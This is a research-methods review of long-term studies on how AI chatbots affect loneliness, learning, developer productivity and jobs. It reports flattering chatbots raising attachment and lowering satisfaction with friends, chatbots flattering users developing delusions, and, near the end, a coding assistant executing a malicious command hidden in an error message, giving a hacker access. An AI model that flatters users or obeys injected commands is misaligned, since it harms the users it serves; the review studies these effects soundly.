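**Panels without randomisation.** A panel can run for years and lets people use AI as they like, but it gives only weak evidence of cause and effect. *Living with AI Companions* tests whether chatbot use lowers well-being by reducing time with other people. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the data would look the same if people lost touch with friends first and then turned to a chatbot. With three surveys, they could measure chatbot use in the first, time with others in the second and well-being in the third. That would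 put the events in order, although a divorce or an illness could still cause all three.

In a natural experiment, an outside event divides people into groups roughly as a random draw would. A regulator may block a chatbot in one country, or a company may launch it in one region months before another. Researchers can then compare changes in the two places, if outcomes in both were following similar trends beforehand. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), which reports the French results, cites a study of social media and mental health that used the different dates on which Facebook opened to American colleges.

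National registers of earnings, sick leave or prescriptions suit this design because they cover whole populations and lose track of few people. But they rarely record who uses AI, and they contain nothing on loneliness or trust. A change in prescriptions may appear long after people first became unwell.

**Simulated users.** A language model can play a vulnerable user through hundreds of conversations without putting anyone at risk. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a way to study dangers that have not yet appeared in real use. They warn that simulated lives become unrealistic over long periods, that personas can turn into stereotypes, and that a simulator cannot reveal risks absent from its training data. In the Oxford medical study, results from simulated patients did not predict how real people would do, even in a single sitting. Simulation can help decide which conversations to study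 with real people, but a commissioner should not accept it as evidence about people.

If money allows, the strongest practical design is probably an encouragement experiment inside a longer panel study. Researchers can use the random encouragement to estimate the causal effect in the first weeks or months, then use later surveys to see whether it lasts.

### Outcomes and scales

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) divides well-being into cognitive capacity, social health, emotional well-being, and identity and agency. Researchers can use this list to check whether a study has overlooked a plausible harm. For example, a tutoring product might make pupils more confident (identity and agency) while weakening their recall (cognitive capacity), and a study that measured only one of these effects would mislead the people who commissioned it.

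For most of these outcomes researchers use a validated scale, a set of questions that others have already tested on large groups to check that it measures what it is meant to. Studies of chatbots have used the following:

- the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which asks how isolated people feel and comes in versions with eight or three questions
- the Lubben Social Network Scale, which asks about contact with family and friends
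- the craving questions of the Affective Dependence Scale, which Fang and colleagues reworded to refer to a chatbot instead of a person
- the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which covers compulsive use that disrupts someone's life
- the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, a broad measure of psychological and social well-being used in *Living with AI Companions*

Feeling lonely and being alone are different, so a good study measures both. Fréget and colleagues combine the three-question loneliness scale with counts of the lunches and dinners people ate alone in the past week and of their meetings with friends and relatives. These counts rely on memory, but mood probably affects them less than it affects a rating of loneliness.

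Some measures can't have a true baseline. People can't report how much they depend on a chatbot before they have used it, so Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use. Any dependence that developed in that week became part of the baseline. The average score at that point was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so it also had almost no room to fall.

Satisfaction with the product should not be the main outcome. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that participants in the French experiment enjoyed their AI conversations but ended the month lonelier than the comparison group. Similarly, the flattering GPT-4o update passed its A/B test largely because users liked it in the moment.

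Software can also estimate someone's loneliness or mood from their messages, without a questionnaire. Mitchell and colleagues consider such scores weak approximations unless researchers validate them for the setting, and point out that people may have feelings they never put into words. For now, it seems safer to use these scores alongside questionnaires than in place of them.

### Length and measurement points

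The length of a study should depend on the suspected mechanism. Emotional dependence might develop within weeks, while the loss of a professional skill could take a year or more. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how early excitement about a tool fades as people learn what it can do, and how they then build it into their routines or abandon it. A study that ends in the first month may measure little more than that early excitement.

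Frequent surveys show when a change happened, but they tire people and remind them that they are being studied. Fang and colleagues sent a short survey every day and the main scales every week. Fréget and colleagues surveyed people twice, 28 days apart, which was cheaper and less intrusive, but two surveys can't distinguish a steady rise in loneliness from a jump in the first week that was already fading. For a year-long study, surveys at the start and after one, three, six and twelve months would be a reasonable compromise. If participants agree to share their usage records, these can cover the time between surveys without adding questions.

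### How many people to recruit

The number of participants a study needs depends mainly on the smallest effect worth detecting. Researchers usually express this as a standardised effect, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). In Fang and colleagues' trial, the standard deviation of loneliness was 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 4, so *d* = 0.1 would be a difference of less than a tenth of a point. A difference that small would barely matter to one person, but could matter a great deal across a product's hundreds of millions of users.

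For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which falsely detects an effect one time in twenty if the AI has none. The 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of size *d*.

At *d* = 0.1, each group needs 1,570 people at the end of the study. If a quarter of participants drop out, researchers must recruit 1,570 / 0.75, or about 2,090, per group.

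Now suppose this is an encouragement study and the nudge changes the behaviour of only half the group. The difference between the groups halves to 0.05. Because the formula squares *d*, the required number quadruples to 6,280 people, or about 8,370 recruits, per group. At the 17.1 percent take-up in *Directional AI Advice*, a study would need about 34 times as many people as one in which everybody used the chatbot. It is therefore often better to spend money on a stronger nudge than on more recruits.

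*Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the public registry entry for the French experiment, reports that the researchers planned to recruit 10,000 people and expected to keep 8,000, or 4,000 per group. They calculated that this would let them detect an effect of 0.06, close to the 0.063 the formula gives. Both figures refer to the effect of the instruction. If only half of those instructed followed it, the smallest detectable effect of the conversations themselves would be about 0.125.

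The formula also helps interpret a study that found no effect. Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day trial had 183 participants. If the groups were equal in size and nobody dropped out, a trial that large has 80 percent power only for effects of about 0.41 or larger, so it could easily miss effects of 0.1 or 0.2.

Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by adjusting for each person's score at the start. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment roughly halves the required sample. Even with this adjustment, a trial of this size is unsuitable for studying rare harms, because a harm that affects one user in 10,000 would probably not occur in it.

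### Preregistration

A preregistered study has a public, dated plan that researchers file before they see the results. The French team registered its plan on 3 January 2026, about three weeks before the daily conversations began. The plan specifies the intention-to-treat effect as the main result, the equation for estimating it, the subgroups the team will examine, and the checks it will run on missing data. The researchers had tried out the surveys and the instruction on 1,000 people beforehand.

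The researchers predicted opposite outcomes under different mechanisms, so almost any result would fit one of their hypotheses. Their plan is valuable mainly because it stops them from choosing the most striking of many possible analyses after seeing the results.

Osmonbekov gives the final size of the French experiment as 12,365 people, more than the planned 10,000. Extra recruits do no harm if the researchers settled the number before looking at the outcomes, but recruiting until a result becomes significant would invalidate the test. The team committed in its plan to documenting any departure from it, and a commissioner should ask to see that record.

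A plan should also state the size below which an effect would be too small to matter. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of Character.AI users, set this limit at 0.10. With such a limit, researchers running a large enough study can conclude that any effect is negligible, which is more useful than reporting that they found none.

### Dropout

Dropout distorts results most when different kinds of people leave each group. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people and ended with 981. After random assignment, they excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days running, averaged fewer than ten messages a session or used the wrong version of the chatbot. A version that people disliked could have lost its unhappiest users and looked better as a result.

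Researchers can look for selective dropout by comparing how many people left each group, when they left, and how they differed at the start from those who stayed. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), a four-week study, reports all three checks.

A test that finds no significant difference in dropout can mislead if it leaves out one of the groups. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a three-week trial with three AI groups and a group without AI. Dropout was 15.7 percent in the AI groups and 10 percent in the group without AI, and the paper reports no significant difference across conditions. But the published statistics fit a comparison of three groups, so the test probably left out the group without AI. If the trial's 1,400 participants were split equally, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in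 a hundred. The AI groups had to complete twelve sessions and the other group only two surveys, which may explain the gap. Giving the group without AI a task of similar length would have helped.

When dropout differs between groups, researchers can calculate how much it might affect the result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports losses of only about 5 percent in each of its first two studies, but the losses differed between groups, so the researchers used Lee bounds. They remove the highest scorers from the group that kept more people until both groups have kept the same share, then calculate the effect. They repeat this with the lowest scorers removed instead. The true effect for people who would have stayed in either group should lie between the two results, provided that being in the group that kept more people never makes anyone less likely to stay.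 In both studies, the AI still had an advantage under these bounds.

The method works well when the groups' dropout rates differ slightly, but if one group keeps 80 percent of its members and the other keeps 50 percent, the bounds may be too wide to be useful. Preventing dropout with fair pay and short surveys is usually easier than correcting for it later.

### Other threats to the result

People in a comparison group may start using AI, which makes the two groups more alike and the AI's effect look smaller than it is. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 31 percent of the group without AI left the page during the task. The researchers found direct traces of possible AI use, such as emojis or pieces of a chatbot conversation, for 6 percent of the group, and sudden jumps in word count for another 7 percent.

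A short experiment can avoid leakage. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 1 percent of students who were forbidden to use AI did so, while use was about 61 percentage points higher among students who were allowed it. Researchers can't supervise people for a year, so a long study should ask both groups about their AI use in every survey and base its calculations on the actual difference in use.

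Participants may also behave differently because someone is observing them. A likely sign is AI use that jumps when the study begins and then drifts back towards its earlier level. Researchers can check for this by asking participants to donate their older conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 825,000 interactions that 300 people obtained under European data protection law and gave to researchers. But donors are self-selected, and in *The Rise of AI Companions* only 237 of 1,131 participants shared their chats.

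Self-reports often disagree with logs. METR warns that developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable. Reporting errors are more serious when they differ between groups. If lonely people overstate their chatbot use more than others do, a survey will show a link between loneliness and use even if none exists. An error that affects everyone equally mostly makes a result less precise. Researchers can test for unequal errors by checking whether the gap between reported and recorded use grows with loneliness among participants who share their logs. Logs have errors too. Fang and colleagues had to estimate time spent in text chats from the messages, and some of METR's developers found it hard to time a task because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

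Testing many outcomes at once produces false alarms. The French plan has five primary measures of well-being. If AI had no effect and the five measures were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant is 23 percent. A lone significant result among many is a warning sign of a false alarm, especially if the plan didn't treat that outcome as important.

Researchers can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence. The sycophancy trial used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which holds the strongest result to the 5 percent threshold divided by the number of tests, then relaxes the threshold step by step for the other results. Fréget and colleagues chose the Romano–Wolf method, which misses fewer real effects because it also accounts for how answers about loneliness and depression tend to be correlated.

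Finally, the developer may replace the model mid-study. This usually appears as an abrupt change in every AI group's logs around the release date. *Bowling with ChatGPT* documents growth in conversations where users followed a suggestion from ChatGPT, particularly after the release of GPT-4o. Researchers whose panel spanned the release could mistake such a change for a gradual effect of long use.

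If a new model is released during the study, randomised groups that run at the same time remain comparable, but the result becomes an average over two models. Researchers can avoid this by using a pinned version if the developer agrees to provide one. Otherwise they should record the model and date of each conversation and enrol people in stages, so that a release reaches some participants in their second week and others in their tenth. They can then separate the effect of the new model from the effect of time in the study. Fréget and colleagues let participants use any tool, so their result describes AI chatbots as French adults used them in early 2026 and is weak evidence about any particular model.

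### Consent, privacy and stopping rules

A year of conversations with a chatbot may contain more about a person than their medical file. Fang and colleagues obtained explicit consent to collect conversations and analyse individual data, and OpenAI removed identifying details before passing the text and audio to MIT. Even so, Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may disclose more in free text than they agreed to share. In a long study, it is sensible to ask for consent again at each survey and to let people delete conversations. Participants will also write about partners, children and colleagues who have not consented, which is a good reason to keep the raw text away from most of the research team.

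Collecting less data is the surest way to protect participants' privacy. The French researchers never saw any conversations and instead asked participants to record the days on which they had one. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device, so analysts can see patterns in the group but learn little about any individual. However, researchers who can't read the conversations won't notice if a participant writes about suicide.

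Some dangers are too serious to study directly. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose proxy tasks that resemble a high-stakes situation without exposing participants to harm. Similarly, healthy participants in the Oxford study sought advice about invented symptoms.

Fang and colleagues gave participants details of mental health support in the consent form and at the end of each survey, and monitored daily use for extreme cases, of which they found none. Time spent is a poor guide to distress, though, because someone in crisis may use a chatbot for only five minutes a day. A study that already measures mood every week or month can use those answers too. Before recruiting anyone, researchers should settle four rules:

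1. Which answers trigger help. Any mention of self-harm should, as should a rise in depression scores above a set amount. A named clinician should then contact the participant within a fixed time, such as 24 hours.
2. What happens when someone stops using the chatbot. They should be free to leave altogether, but researchers should invite them to keep answering the surveys. Otherwise the people whom the product harmed will vanish from the results.
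3. Who can halt the study. An independent monitor should compare the groups on dates fixed in advance. Five looks at the data, each at the 5 percent level, raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14 percent, so each look needs a stricter threshold. It is reasonable to stop for harm on weaker evidence than for benefit.
4. How the study ends. Participants may have become attached to a chatbot that the researchers are about to take away, so they need to know the end date from the start and have someone to contact afterwards.

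## What completed long-term studies have found

Trials of how chatbots affect wellbeing have mostly lasted three or four weeks, and most found no change in how lonely or unhappy people were. They also found that people grew attached to some chatbots and became more willing to ask them for advice. Research on skills and jobs uses other designs, from classroom experiments to analyses of payroll records.

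### Loneliness and wellbeing over a few weeks

In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues, including OpenAI staff, compared three versions of ChatGPT and three types of conversation. The 981 people who completed the trial exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. According to the paper's revised abstract, the assigned conditions had no significant effects.

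A summary from the MIT Media Lab instead links personal conversations to more loneliness but less emotional dependence, and non-personal conversations to more dependence, especially among heavy users. Anyone quoting the trial should check which version of the results they have. Differences that depend on the version of the analysis were probably not large, though the trial could also have missed small effects. With about 327 people per chatbot version, it had a good chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.22, but not one of 0.1.

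Everyone in the previous trial used a chatbot. In a 21-day trial by Guingrich and Graziano, the comparison group instead played word games such as Wordle, while the other group chatted with Replika, a companion app, for at least ten minutes a day. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof and did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. Of the 183 participants, 155 finished, and among them the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and on day 14, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

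This trial also shows why researchers shouldn't simply ask people what a chatbot has done for them. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to report that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, with a strong correlation of 0.71 by day 21. But how humanlike they found Replika was not significantly correlated with their scores on an 18-question scale of social health. Either the benefits were too subtle for the scale to detect, or people who liked Replika gave it credit for things it hadn't done.

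*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial with 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied the strength of the model's relationship-building behaviour, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether people discussed personal matters or government policy. Neither relationship-building nor memory made a detectable difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

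To check whether personal conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long participants with a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once. People who spent the month on personal conversations had about the same emotional health as this group, while those who debated policy had somewhat better emotional health. This comparison is weaker than the others in the study because the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month of use or a single session. If the comparison holds, people who discussed their problems with the model missed a benefit they could have had from a different kind of conversation.

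In the French experiment by Fréget and colleagues, by contrast, the group asked to have daily AI conversations ended up lonelier. Differences in trial design may explain why. Fang and colleagues compared one chatbot with another, as did the randomised part of the British trial, so neither could detect an effect that all chatbots share. The Replika trial had a suitable comparison group but far too few people to detect a small effect. The French experiment had both a suitable comparison group and more than 12,000 participants, so it is the best evidence so far on whether taking up such conversations makes people lonelier. Given the British result on topics, some of the French effect may have come from dwelling on personal problems every day, with or without a chatbot.

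### Attachment and flattery

People can become attached to a chatbot without being any happier or sadder for it. To study this, Kirk and colleagues needed to control how warm a model was, in small steps, and to stop participants from changing it. They used a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing a reply). If *h* is the activation at one layer of the model and *v* is the vector, the model continues its computation with

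h + λv

where λ sets the strength. The researchers used five values of λ. At −1 the model was cold and formal. At +1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and told users about itself. At 0 it behaved as its developer had released it. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a change of manner halfway through, the steered model's behaviour shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Models that had only received written instructions about their manner shifted by about four points.

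In the first session, participants rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm models and come to like the cold ones more. They rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. A company that tests its models on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm one after a month.

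Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Each week participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over, and users of the warmer models scored about 6 points higher on average. They also expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and 23 percent of participants came to want the conversations more while liking them less. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person will show it for every 23 who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one. The figure is one in 11 when people use a warm model for personal conversations instead of a cold one for policy debates.

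These figures need some caution because they show a trend in a few questionnaire answers over four weeks, not a diagnosis of dependence. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of a pleasant routine. The researchers also tested behaviour by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 percent did so. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had used the model once, although this comparison is again between groups that the researchers had not randomised. On average, warm models did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones.

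Attachment peaked at a warmth setting (λ) of about 0.5 and was lower at 1, where people seem to have found the model overbearing. Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was about as warm as theirs at a λ of 0.28. Popular chatbots were thus moving towards the level that produced the most attachment, possibly without anyone intending it.

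*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial of flattery, a related trait. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues gave different groups a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or no AI at all. Because GPT-4o tends to flatter even without instructions to do so, a second pass removed any praise or agreement from the neutral version's replies. The analysis covered 1,364 people. Those with a chatbot discussed personal decisions with it, many of them unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

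At the start of such a study, most people would rather take a personal problem to a friend than to a chatbot. The flattering version narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral version. Its users also rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions lower, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. The lower satisfaction was statistically associated with how close the chatbot came to friends and family in making people feel understood. This fits the researchers' view that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends.

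The paper's title makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. Of the four main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice changed significantly. The lower satisfaction comes from a measure that the researchers had preregistered as exploratory. The "more effortful" part comes from a separate experiment with 592 people. After a single conversation with a flattering chatbot, they expected that a friend or relative would need more effort to understand them, but nobody measured whether this was true. The main comparison is with a neutral chatbot, so the trial measures the added effect of flattery but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

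Users won't necessarily avoid flattering models if companies give them a choice. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three versions unlabeled, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

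### Heavy use, loneliness and the direction of cause

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes by the end, whichever version they had. News stories usually report this result, but it does not show that use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to talk.

Heavy users of a chatbot can be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, the lonely half have empty evenings and talk to the chatbot for twelve minutes a day, while the others talk to it for four. A researcher who compares heavy with light users will find that every heavy user is lonely and no light user is. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would correct the comparison in this example, but not in real life, where some people's circumstances get worse during the study and lead them to talk more.

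The MIT Media Lab summary states this limit and reports that people who tend to form strong attachments in relationships, and people who saw the AI as a friend, were more likely to experience negative effects. Some of the difference between heavy and light users may therefore have existed before the trial began.

The study behind Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) found lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. But people with few friends and low spirits are the most likely to seek such support, so their low wellbeing may have come first, a possibility often left out of headlines.

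A panel can improve on this by measuring both things repeatedly. In the twelve-month study by Folk and Dunn, the question of direction comes down to two equations. If L is loneliness, U is social chatbot use, and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for one survey and the next, then

L₂ = a·L₁ + b·U₁

U₂ = c·U₁ + d·L₁

The terms with *a* and *c* account for people's tendency to stay lonely or keep using chatbots. A positive *d* means that loneliness predicts more chatbot use four months later, while a positive *b* means that chatbot use predicts more loneliness later, beyond what earlier loneliness would predict. Folk and Dunn found both links for emotional isolation, but for the broader measure of social connection they found only the link from loneliness to later chatbot use.

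Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation come and go, while a person's sense of social connection is a more stable trait that a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. That is plausible, but the isolation result may also be a fluke, because it rests on a single question, which gives a noisier answer.

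According to Hedrih, only 26 to 30 percent of participants were using chatbots socially at any one survey, so evidence about the effects of use comes from a minority of the panel. Average use did not rise significantly over the year, so the result probably doesn't just reflect chatbots spreading while people grew lonelier for other reasons. None of the major life events in the surveys was associated with a later increase in use, so an event such as a breakup is unlikely to explain the pattern, though a slower change might.

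The panel therefore gives fairly good evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, since this appeared on both measures. Its evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier is much weaker, but the French experiment, which used random assignment, found an effect in the same direction. Both processes probably occur. If so, comparisons of heavy and light users will exaggerate the harm of chatbots, because they include loneliness that people felt before they started using them.

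What people use the chatbot for probably matters too. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practised it with an AI were more likely to have it than those who used the AI for something unrelated. Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

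### Skills after the AI is taken away

A study of learning has to separate what pupils can do with AI from what they have learned. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this by taking the AI away before the test. They studied nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The experiment covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

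The researchers compared three kinds of practice. Some pupils used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group used only textbooks and notes. At the end of each session, all pupils took a test without help.

| | Practice problems solved, compared with the control group | Later test without AI, compared with the control group |
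|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48 percent more | 17 percent worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127 percent more | About the same |

These figures, which KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports side by side, show that a school judging by practice results alone would have wrongly concluded that both products were a great success. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", getting through the problems without learning to solve them. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented the loss, but pupils who used it learned no more than pupils working alone, even though they solved more practice problems.

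The study tested pupils straight after practice, so it can't show whether those who fell behind caught up over the following weeks or whether a year of such practice would widen the gap. The researchers also assigned whole classes to each kind of practice, and fifty classes give less information than 1,000 individually assigned pupils would. Both products ran on GPT-4, which is now old. Newer models may explain mathematics better, but pupils can still copy their answers.

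Members of the same group have since studied teachers. FutureEd reports on a 2026 draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, based on an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private Turkish schools in spring 2025. Alp Sungu, who worked on both studies, suspects that teachers used AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the material was not good enough as a result. If he is right, teachers' use of AI can affect pupils, and a study that records only pupils' own use would miss that effect.

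### The disappearing comparison group

In 2025, METR ran the first version of its experiment, with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. Because the random draw was between tasks, every developer served as their own comparison group. Before the draw, they forecast how long each task would take without AI, which allowed the researchers to adjust for difficulty:

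log(actual time) = α + β·AI + γ·log(forecast time)

Here AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use it and 0 otherwise. A β of about 0.17 means that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, which is what METR found. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, as Fortune reported, and still believed afterwards that it had. The main weakness was the small sample. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives the confidence interval as 2 to 39 percent longer, so the slowdown could have been trivial or very large.

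The follow-up, published in February 2026, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR considers these estimates unreliable because so many developers declined to take part or withheld tasks, so they are weak evidence of a turnaround since the first trial or of a smaller gain for new recruits.

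The damage from developers' choice of which tasks to submit is easy to underestimate, because the random draw still worked properly for every task they did submit. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would cut the time by half on four of them and by 5 percent on the other six, for an average saving of 23 percent. If the developer withholds the first four because they would be painful without AI, the experiment will correctly measure a 5 percent saving on the remaining six, but that figure will understate the saving across the developer's whole job.

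*An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's judgement that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, though METR's data are only very weak evidence of how much more. The 2025 slowdown remains a valid result for those developers and the tools of that time, but people still often wrongly use it as evidence about current tools.

Research on companionship is starting to face the same difficulty. A third of the people in the British trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, most of them through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. Researchers can ask a control group not to use the study's chatbot, but the participants have others on their phones. People who use no AI at all will soon be mainly those who dislike it or have no use for it, which makes them a poor guide to how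 everyone else would be without it.

Comparison groups last longer when someone other than the participant controls access to the AI. The Turkish school was able to keep pupils away from AI during a lesson and a test. An employer could give a new tool to half its offices in January and to the rest in July. But such studies cover only the uses an institution can control, which excludes most private conversations with chatbots.

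### Jobs and pay

To study AI's effects on jobs, researchers can use tax and payroll records instead of recruiting volunteers. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that AI chatbots might affect, including software development, teaching and journalism. Humlum and Vestergaard used the surveys to find out who used AI, which the records do not show, and linked the answers to national records of earnings and working hours.

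Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in pay among workers who took up chatbots with the change among workers who did not. They made a similar comparison between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't. If pay rises by 5 percent in both groups, the estimated effect is zero, even if one group earned more to begin with. The researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and their confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Users reported saving only about 3 percent of their working time, which helps explain the lack of a significant effect on pay.

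This is strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots in Denmark, but it could miss a fall in hiring, because a survey of workers leaves out people who never get a job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied hiring in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

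The two findings can both be true. Employers may hire fewer beginners without changing existing staff or their pay, and the two countries' labour markets differ. But the American study measures exposure by occupation and has no data on which workers or firms used AI. Interest rates also rose at about the same time, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The researchers adjusted for shocks that hit whole firms, which accounts for some of these effects, but a firm short of money might well cut its youngest programmers first. Both studies use data from 2025 or earlier, so they do not show how later, more capable systems are affecting employment.

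### How long these studies lasted

The studies differ widely in length, and those that ran longest had the least control over who used AI.

| Study | Length | Contact with the AI | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Four sessions in one school term | Practice during 90-minute sessions | Pupils without AI |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | At least 10 minutes on most days | Word games |
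| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns | Mainly a neutral chatbot |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | About 5 minutes a day on average | Other versions of ChatGPT |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | Colder versions of the model |
| METR, 2025 trial | Several months | As much as developers wanted on permitted tasks | The same developers' tasks without AI |
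| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | Whatever people chose | The same people at earlier surveys |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | About two years | Whatever people chose | Workers and workplaces with less chatbot use |

The amount of contact may matter as much as the number of weeks. Five minutes a day for four weeks is about two and a half hours. Participants in the Replika trial who did the minimum spent a little over three hours on their task, and those in the British trial talked to the model for between 100 and 200 minutes in total. Someone who talks to a chatbot for half an hour every evening exceeds all of these totals in a week. The trials can show how light, regular use affects ordinary people, but the cases that worry clinicians and courts usually involve far heavier use.

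Hardly any of this research shows what happens after a study ends. Guingrich and Graziano sent participants a short survey four weeks after their trial ended. In the British trial, only participants who had used the model a single time returned a month later, so it is unknown whether the attachment that grew over four weeks of use lasted beyond the final session.

The longest controlled study listed in Mitchell and colleagues' overview ran for twelve weeks. "Long-term" therefore currently means about a month, and three months at most, for claims that AI use causes a change in someone's wellbeing, and a year for claims about which changes tend to come first. Records of pay and employment go back further, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so no study of its effects can yet cover much more than four years. It is still unclear whether the small effects seen after three or four weeks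 grow, level off or disappear with further use, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge about their own results.

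## Finding a risk that no existing test covers

The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on hazards in food, uses "emerging risk" to mean either a newly identified hazard to which people may be significantly exposed, or a known hazard to which exposure or susceptibility has unexpectedly increased. The same definition works for AI with the added condition that no standard test yet measures the harm.

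One Reddit post collected for *Move Fast and Mend Things* describes a new hazard. A coding assistant hit an error while installing software and ran a malicious command hidden in the error message, which gave a hacker access to the user's computer. Sexual deepfakes are an older hazard that reached many more people once the tools became cheap. Flattery is also old, but it becomes more dangerous when people developing delusions start confiding in chatbots.

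These differences affect where evaluators should look. An engineer can find the hidden-command problem by probing the coding assistant. Probing a chatbot is less likely to reveal that vulnerable people have begun to rely on it, because the chatbot may behave exactly as it did a year ago.

### Sources of signals and their blind spots

People often describe a problem on a forum before any developer or regulator acknowledges it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), a study of two Reddit communities, lists emotional dependency, perceived manipulation and loss of agency among the harms that show up in forum posts but are hard to observe in technical audits.

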